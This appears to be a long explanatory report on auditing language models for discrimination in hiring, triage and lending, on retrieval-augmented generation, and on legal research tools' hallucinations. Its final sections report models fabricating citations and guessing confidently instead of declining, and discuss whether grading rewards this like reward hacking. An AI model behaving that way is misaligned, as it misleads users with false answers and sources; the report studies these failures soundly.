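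Finally, auditors calculate the gap, which is the share of favourable decisions in one set of versions minus the share in the other. They often also report a flip rate, the share of pairs where the decision changed in either direction. A model can have a high flip rate and no gap if the changes favour both groups equally often.

### Telling a gap from chance

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs of résumés through a screening model. The model selects both versions in 260 pairs and rejects both in 680. In 40 pairs it selects only the version with a man's name, and in 20 only the version with a woman's name. It has therefore selected 30% of the men and 28% of the women, and the gap is

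(40 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 2 percentage points.

Only the 60 split pairs bear on whether this gap is due to chance. If the name made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired decisions, compares the imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

*z* = (40 − 20) ÷ √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6.

Chance alone gives a *z* this far from zero about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the auditor has fairly good evidence of a gap but only a rough idea of its size.

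Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 men with 1,000 unrelated women, selection rates of 30% and 28% would give a *z* of only about 1.0, because differences between the applicants would add noise. Even with pairing, an auditor needs about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points when the two members receive different decisions in 6% of pairs. Auditors should also vary the base documents. A thousand pairs made from ten résumés contain less information than a thousand made from separate résumés, because any quirk in one résumé affects a hundred pairs.

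Testing many attributes creates false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 tests of an unbiased model would produce one apparent bias on average. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of attributes they test. With 20 attributes, a result would count only if chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time, and the 2-point gap above would no longer qualify.

### The gap, the ratio and the four-fifths rule

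A gap of a few percentage points between selection rates can be a large relative difference. If a tool selects 10% of one group and 7% of another, the ratio of the rates is 0.7, so members of the second group are 30% less likely to be selected. American employment practice has long used a rule of thumb based on this ratio, called the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines issued in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in this example falls below that threshold.

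The rule and the significance test can disagree. The screening model in the earlier example easily passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 28 to 30, or 0.93, even though there is good evidence that names changed its decisions. If 10 of 100 applicants from one group and 7 of 100 from another get through, the tool fails the rule, though chance could easily explain the three-person difference. The rule is a first screen for disparate impact among real applicants, not a test of whether a protected attribute itself changed a decision. Its official backing has weakened with the EEOC's retreat from disparate-impact cases.

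A ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites American figures for a common type of home loan in 2023, when lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Black applicants were nearly three times as likely to be denied, but the ratio of the shares who were not denied, 83.4% and 94.2%, is 0.89, which would pass a four-fifths test. These figures don't adjust for income or credit history, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from discrimination. An audit should report the rate for each group and the number of people in it, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

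### Medical triage and treatment advice

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) used a model to help write 500 emergency cases for *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, then gave 24 versions of each case to nine other models. One version had no social description, and the rest added a label such as Black, high-income, transgender or unhoused. Each model answered four questions about each version, covering urgency, further tests, level of care and the need for a mental health assessment, for a total of 432,000 answers.

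Differences in urgency were small, about 3% in the two models where they were significant. Differences in mental health recommendations were larger. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for patients labelled unhoused than for the same patients without a label. Models also recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients. The expanded version of the study, published in 2025, covered 1,000 cases, 32 labels and more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes similar patterns across all nine models.

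An unneeded psychiatric assessment can stigmatise a patient and distract from the complaint that brought them in. But a label can also be medically relevant. For example, a homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed when a housed patient wouldn't. An audit with explicit labels shows which labels change a model's recommendations, and clinicians then have to judge whether the changes are justified. The most extreme result so far is hard to justify. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks*, and the model recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups under GPT-4o. GPT-5 has since been superseded, but the result is a reason not to assume that a newer model will be fairer.

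Young and Matthews used the subtler signals of sex and first name. Five models assigned each patient an urgency level on the five-point scale that most American emergency departments use. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions of a patient received different levels, ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. Nemotron's high rate is better evidence of its instability than of how it treats women. It gave different levels in 63.5% of pairs even when Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex, which should have left the two texts practically identical.

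The direction of the flips is more informative. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped in 12.0% of pairs and gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, a net disadvantage for women of about 4 percentage points. With the identifying details removed, it flipped almost as often, but equally in both directions. Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller bias against women, and Nemotron a slight one against men. Comparing group averages would not have revealed the problem with DeepSeek, because the shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by 2.4 points, within the 5 points that Young and Matthews had set in advance as acceptable.

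The models received only written summaries, while a triage nurse also sees how a patient looks, breathes and walks. The gaps are therefore evidence about how the models process text, and may not match those in a working emergency department.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health appeared to do better on this measure. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 cases in 16 versions each and found no significant effect of race or sex. It recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but with so few errors to compare, the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. In one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it underestimated the urgency in four of eight responses for the Black patient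 and one of eight for the white patient. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 28% of the time. The study therefore doesn't establish or rule out bias. In its main test, the product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, a serious problem for all patients.

### Lending and dialect

Agarwal and colleagues tested how an applicant's neighbourhood affects models' mortgage decisions. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and made a second version of each, set in a mostly white area of the same metropolitan region with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan were the same in both versions. On average across five states and the three groups, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-area version 12.0 percentage points more often, a related finance-specialised model 8.8 points more often and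 Qwen2.5-7B 4.1 points more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions set in mostly white areas.

Mistral-7B had almost no gap in its decisions between minority-area and white-area applications, but it gave different reasons for them. In New York, when it denied both the Hispanic-area and white-area versions of an application, it listed "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area ones. Applicants can do little about "Other", and American credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons so that applicants can dispute them or fix the problem before applying again. The finance-specialised model cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the applications contained no credit history.

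These gaps probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents outright and left out credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. Lenders had actually denied all the applications, and the four models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that most of the models had not been trained on.

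Tripathy and Buckmann found no such gap when they changed only the applicant's name. Across their 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, which included credit scores, Gemma 3 12B approved Black and white applicants at the same rate and with the same confidence. But the model's activations still differed by race, and the researchers could reverse decisions by amplifying that difference. They report that their main findings held for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gaps in the neighbourhood audit. A lender that tested Llama-3.1-8B only by changing names might well have approved the model for use.

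Bias can also be concentrated among borderline applicants. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models what interest rate to offer otherwise identical applicants labelled Black or white. The difference in rates was smaller for credit scores above 650, so an audit using only applicants with excellent credit would have found little bias.

Dialect can signal race without a name or label. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Those models are now several generations old, but Arcuschin and colleagues found that some decisions by newer models shifted with an applicant's English proficiency and the formality of their writing. A university may have reason to consider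 how well an applicant writes, but a lender has much less.

### Audits that point in opposite directions

Some audits find women or Black people at a disadvantage, and others find the reverse. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, and every significant gender or race effect in their results favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names.

| Decision | Signal changed | Model | Who did worse |
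|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Names, pronouns and other cues | Several, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Men and applicants without Black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points |
| Mortgage (Agarwal and colleagues) | Neighbourhood | Llama-3.1-8B | Applicants from minority areas, by 12 points on average |
| Mortgage (Tripathy and Buckmann) | Name | Gemma 3 12B | Neither group |
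| Emergency triage (Young and Matthews) | Sex and first name | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Women, by about 4 points |

These results are compatible because the tasks, signals and models differ. The pattern may arise because developers train models to avoid the most familiar forms of discrimination, such as rejecting someone with a Black-sounding name. This training may overcorrect when the cue is obvious and have less effect when it is indirect, such as a neighbourhood. Tripathy and Buckmann cite earlier studies that found such overcorrection, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of these differences. Realistic hiring context can also bring back a bias that a sparse test didn't reveal.

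Arcuschin and colleagues also deliberately limited their search to hidden biases, so they excluded any attribute that a model often cited when explaining its decisions. Their results are therefore not a complete account of how these models treat men and women.

Opposite biases don't cancel out. A hiring model that favours women does not help a woman who waits too long in an emergency department, and Title VII also protects men and white applicants. Auditors should therefore test for gaps in both directions and report results for each task and group separately instead of averaging them.

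### *Mobley v. Workday*

Audits show what a model does with test documents. Finding out whether a deployed product has harmed anyone requires records of real applicants, which usually become available only through litigation. The most prominent case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a California federal court in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

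Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court held that Workday was not an employment agency, but could plausibly be the employers' "agent" because they had delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. A software vendor can therefore face a discrimination claim directly. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people who may have been affected can choose to join. When Workday objected to the possible size of the group, Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

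In their amended complaint of March 2026, the plaintiffs alleged that the tools used medical leave and gaps in employment, which could act as proxies for disability (HR Dive, 2026). On June 22, Lin allowed nationwide claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the conduct from its California headquarters (Miller (2026) quotes the ruling in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). Lawyers at Duane Morris note that this was not a final ruling on the merits. In July, Lin also refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

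More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On November 10, Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up and to refuse to certify the wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday contends there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The company also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

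So far the case consists of allegations and procedural rulings, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. It has also not been established that the tools are language models. Bot Mutiny lists three disputed features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two different companies built them, and older matching software could perform all three functions. The case matters for the legal responsibility of anyone who sells or uses automated hiring tools, but it is not evidence of how language models treat applicants.

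The missing age data matter because a test for disparate impact, unlike a paired audit, needs information about real applicants. An employer that never records age, race or disability can't check its own outcomes for disparate impact, and may be unable to rebut a claim later. The records should also include the tool's score and the recruiter's decision, because a biased score can lead to a rejection when the recruiter follows it.

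### What BBQ measures

Most buyers have to judge a model before any lawsuit and may not have run an audit, so they turn to the developer's published results. These often include scores on BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a 2021 test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. Its categories include age, disability, gender, race, religion and sexual orientation.

Each question comes in an ambiguous and a clear version. The ambiguous version might describe an older and a younger colleague setting up a new laptop, then ask who had trouble with it. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The clear version adds that the younger colleague had trouble, so the correct answer is the younger colleague, even though this goes against the stereotype.

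BBQ measures accuracy on both versions and the direction of the errors. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1),

where the stereotyped share is the proportion of answers following the stereotype among those that named someone. Suppose a model correctly answers "can't tell" to 980 of 1,000 questions, and 15 of its other 20 answers follow the stereotype. The stereotyped share is 75%, and the score is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. The low score is accurate as a measure of how often stereotypes affected the answers. But when this model did pick a person, it followed the stereotype three times out of four.

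OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported BBQ results in system cards. The cards usually give accuracy on ambiguous and disambiguated questions, and Anthropic's have also included bias scores. Anthropic's cards have also covered political even-handedness, which is separate from discrimination by race or sex.

A good BBQ score is weak evidence that a hiring tool is fair, because the tasks are different. A model can do well on the ambiguous questions by learning to answer "can't tell", but a tool that ranks 500 applicants has to put someone first. BBQ questions also make the social groups fairly obvious, whereas a résumé may reveal them only through a name, a college or a gap in employment. And BBQ doesn't measure whether two equally qualified people get the same score, so a model could answer every question correctly and still have the 2-point gap in the résumé example.

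System cards also describe the model on its own, whereas a hiring product adds the vendor's instructions, the employer's settings and a cut-off score, any of which can change which applicants pass. Testing the product for discrimination requires running paired résumés through it as the employer has configured it, and repeating the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

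## Giving the model evidence to work from

A model without access to documents answers from what its weights retained in training. The obvious remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Commercial legal research tools and chatbots that search the web work this way.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant for the highest safe dose of a drug in a patient with kidney disease. A typical system goes through five steps:

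1. It turns the question into a search query, sometimes by using the pharmacist's own words unchanged.
2. It searches a collection of documents. A keyword search looks for matching words. Many systems instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists, and look for passages whose lists are close to the query's.
3. It ranks the passages and keeps the best few.
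4. It puts those passages into the prompt with the question, often labelled with their source and date.
5. The model writes an answer and cites passages for its claims.

The last step is ordinary text generation. The passages make some words more likely, but nothing forces the answer to agree with them, and the model can attach a citation to a sentence that the cited page doesn't support.

One search isn't always enough. To find the height of the world's tallest building, a system may first have to find out which building that is. Some systems therefore search in rounds, using what they have found to write the next query. Huang notes that if a system gets the intermediate fact wrong, its remaining searches can be about the wrong subject, and it may then give a coherent answer about that subject.

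In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) measured how much search results can improve GPT-4's answers. They introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. Some have answers that never change, some have answers that change over time, and some rest on a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. They tested GPT-4 on 500 of the questions, alone and with FreshPrompt, a prompt format that lists Google results from oldest to newest and includes a few worked examples. Relaxed grading checked only the main answer, while strict grading required every claim in the response to be true and current.

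| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 28.6% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 47.0 | 31.4 |

The strict score rose more because the search results also removed false or outdated details from answers whose main point was already right. These gains reflect when they were measured, since GPT-4's training data mostly ended in 2021 and many of the questions concerned later events. A current model would start from a higher score.

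Two other results may be more useful to someone designing a prompt today. GPT-4's strict accuracy rose from 61.4% with one search result to 70.6% with five and 77.6% with fifteen. When Vu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check whether each question had a valid premise, its accuracy on false-premise questions rose from 36.3% to 59.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 56.0% to 35.2%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4's overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. A deployer who changes the model should therefore retest the prompt.

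### Finding out where retrieval failed

Huang separates three failures that can produce the same wrong answer. If the assistant gives the pharmacist an outdated dose, the search may have missed the current guideline. The search may also have found both the current guideline and the one it replaced, and the model may have followed the old one. Or the model may have repeated a dose it learned in training, even though the current guideline was in the prompt. Three changes to the prompt help distinguish these failures.

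| Change | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Add the verified passage by hand | A correct answer suggests that the search missed the passage | The model is probably ignoring or misreading the passage |
| Replace the passage with a plausible false one | The model follows what it is given, so the choice of sources is critical | The model is probably answering from memory |
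| Move the passage to the start, middle or end | The model uses the passage only in some positions | Position is probably not the problem |

It helps to test the verified passage twice, once alone and once among the passages the system found. If the model is right only when the passage is alone, the other passages are misleading it. The false passage should read like a real guideline. Huang describes research in which models readily accepted a coherent false account when it was their only outside source, but crudely swapping one name for another can give a different result. These tests should run on a test copy of the system, so that no pharmacist sees the false dose.

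In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), prompts that added the law to worked examples led to fewer hallucinated references than prompts without the law, in every model tested. Hallucination was much more common in references to precedents (66.9%) than to statutes (14.8%), so a collection of statutes alone might not solve the larger problem of hallucinated precedents.

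These tests show where to spend effort. Let *F* be the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, *U* the share the model answers correctly when it has that passage, and *G* the share it answers correctly without it. Then

overall accuracy = *F* × *U* + (1 − *F*) × *G*.

If *F* is 70%, *U* is 95% and *G* is 20%, accuracy is 72.5%. Accuracy would rise only to 76% if the model used every passage perfectly, but to 87.5% if the search found the passage 90% of the time.

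### The 2024 test of legal research tools

Legal publishers advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) by comparing three of the publishers' tools with GPT-4 without search. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched cases, statutes and regulations, while Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searched only guides written by the company's own lawyers.

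The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy were about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

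Graders with legal expertise read every response and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it cited a source for a key claim that the source did not support. For example, a response would count as hallucinated if it correctly stated that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A response was accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its key claims. Another grader rescored 48 responses and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

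| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The last column follows from the other three. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate matched Lexis+ AI's mainly because it left most responses incomplete. Almost half of the full, sourced answers it gave were wrong or badly sourced.

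GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but the comparison may overstate the benefit because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". The rates for the retrieval tools are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and about 27% to 40% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were longer too, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors. If errors were spread evenly through the text, a 219-word Westlaw answer would have contained one about 22% of the time, so length could account for much of the difference between the two tools. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so their figures aren't estimates of how often lawyers encountered hallucinations in daily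 use.

Magesh and colleagues could often suggest why an answer went wrong because each tool listed the documents it had retrieved. A hallucination could have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more, since Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents but misread them.

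The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff's name and frequent use of the word "judge" made its text look similar to the query. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that courts still applied the "undue burden" test to abortion laws, and cited three articles that all discussed the Supreme Court's decision to abandon it.

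### Whether the figure still holds

Sources still cite the range of 17% to 33% as if it were current. UNC Law Library cited it in June 2026, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) opens with its lower end, one query in six. But the products have changed. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covered neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

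Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search on 200 American legal research questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT 80%. On a combined score that also covered sources and presentation, all four scored higher than a group of practising lawyers who worked without generative AI.

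These scores can't replace the older range. Graders could give partial credit, so 80% accuracy doesn't mean that one answer in five contained an error, although LLRX interprets it that way. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one of them is a Vals AI customer. The market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

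LLRX describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students produced about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based product, as with no AI. Using o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, improved their analysis but introduced hallucinations.

In *United States v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October in which someone filed legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that current products can still fail, but not how often. The 2024 range is out of date as an error rate for products now on sale, though its main lesson, that retrieval reduces hallucination without ending it, still holds. The range also shouldn't be applied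 to a clinic, because the collection, the questions and the kinds of error all differ.

### Citations that don't support the claim

A link to a real page reassures readers even when the page doesn't support the claim it is cited for. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer could sound reasonable and cite a case that did not support it.

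Chatbots that search the open web also make false or poorly sourced claims. In the 2023 FreshQA test, the answer engine Perplexity scored 14.0 points lower under strict grading than under relaxed grading, so about one answer in seven had the main point right but also contained something false or outdated. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT scored 6 points below the average of the specialist products on citing relevant and valid sources. When it could not find a specific judgment or law, it would say so and then answer from memory.

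Neither result measures how often a cited page fails to support its sentence. Huang suggests checking whether the cited material covers the whole statement and whether each citation adds support. A reviewer can answer both questions by opening every cited page in a random sample of citations. If 10 of 200 citations fail, the estimated failure rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that in law the reviewer must also check that the source has authority for the jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding. For example, a real Ohio decision may fully support a sentence but lack authority in Texas.

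### When memory and documents disagree

Adding documents can cause a model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, gave models about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each. Roughly 70% of the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results raised accuracy from 50.4% to 58.0% on biomedical questions, where the model knew less. They lowered it from 82.0% to 76.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, most of which the model could already answer without searching.

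In 19.2% of cases, exactly one of the two answers was correct, either the one with search or the one without. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer with documents in 52.6%, so always trusting the same one would be right only about half the time. In a harsher test where every passage was unhelpful, ordinary retrieval scored more than 50 points lower than no retrieval.

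The researchers' method, also called Astute RAG, makes the conflict visible. The model first writes down what it remembers as a passage. It then groups the passages that agree, labels each passage as coming from memory or from the search, and discards irrelevant ones. Finally, it drafts an answer from each group and picks the most reliable. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model remembered Zachary Levi, and one retrieved document seemed to agree. Four others named Jason Lee, and the model correctly chose Lee. In cases of conflict, the method picked the right answer about 80% of the time.

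The labels contributed little. With them, the method's accuracy was 2.1 points higher than without them on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA, for an overall gain of 0.6. The roughly 1,000 questions were divided among four datasets, so the rise amounts to about six questions and the fall to around two, and chance could explain either. Labels are still worth keeping because a person checking the answer needs to know where each claim came from.

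Counting passages that agree can also mislead, because several web pages may copy one mistaken article, as Huang notes, and several passages written by the model may repeat one error in what it has memorized.

### What a deployer has to decide

A deployer first has to choose the collection of sources. A small, edited one keeps out unreliable material but leaves more questions unanswered, as happened with Ask Practical Law AI. The open web is more current. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT's sources scored higher than the specialist products' only on questions that needed the latest guidance. A hospital would usually do better with its own approved guidelines and current drug labels, plus a rule that the assistant declines to answer when they don't cover the question.

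Even respected collections can contain false material. Westlaw and Lexis briefly included the fake *Varghese* opinion, and UNC Law Library reports that both now place a notice above decisions that discuss fabricated citations. A retrieval system that copies one paragraph from such a decision may omit the notice, so the system should store any warning with every passage from that decision.

No single age limit suits every document. *Brown v. Board of Education* dates from 1954 and is still good law, while guidance issued last month may already have been replaced. LLRX describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about deferring to government agencies, although the Supreme Court had overruled it a month after the model's training data ended. The collection should record when each document took effect and what, if anything, replaced it. Older versions should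 stay available for questions about the past, such as which rule applied on the day of an accident.

The system should use these records before the model writes. Magesh and colleagues found several Westlaw answers that stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case marked as overruled. If so, the software left the bad rule in the answer and omitted the citation that would have exposed it to the reader.

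The deployer needs a written order of priority for conflicting sources, because a model may not work one out reliably. Westlaw's tool once reported that a Nebraska court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. In a pharmacy, a drug's current label might outrank an older guideline, and the patient's record should outrank the model's memory about that patient. The order also depends on whether the task calls for faithfulness or factuality. Some conflicts can't be safely resolved automatically. If one entry in a patient's chart lists a penicillin allergy and a later one lists none, the assistant should show both entries with their dates and leave the decision to a clinician.

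## Checking claims and declining to answer

When the documents don't settle a question, the safest response is to decline to answer, or to leave out the part the documents don't support. Models often answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

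### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. They compare writing a valid statement with a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

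*V*/*E* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess which dates are true and which are false, so the sorting error is about 50% and the writing error is close to 100%.

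Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score even when *p* is 1 in 365. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, might score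 "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first.

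A penalty changes the arithmetic. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer make guessing worthwhile only above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence, respectively. Kalai and colleagues want ordinary benchmarks to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

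### Replies to the argument

Instructions can change how often a model guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and 1.5% when the prompt told it always to make its best guess. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of questions and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers was right.

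This doesn't show that grading taught models to guess in the first place. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested for such a link with 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Models that had gone through post-training, the stages after pretraining, fabricated far more citations than base models did (56.7% against 4.8%). Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. But Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where fabricating was most tempting, and that pattern did not appear. The models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Proving that rewards cause fabrication would require changing the rewards during training.

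The argument from pretraining also doesn't easily explain fake citations. People mention published works in many places, so few should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Whatever the cause, a model that can't search may invent sources when a deployer asks it to "add sources".

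Models can make errors even when they know the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In another of their tests, the prompt described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations, and many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Rewarding "I don't know" may do little for a model that has the facts but confidently combines them badly.

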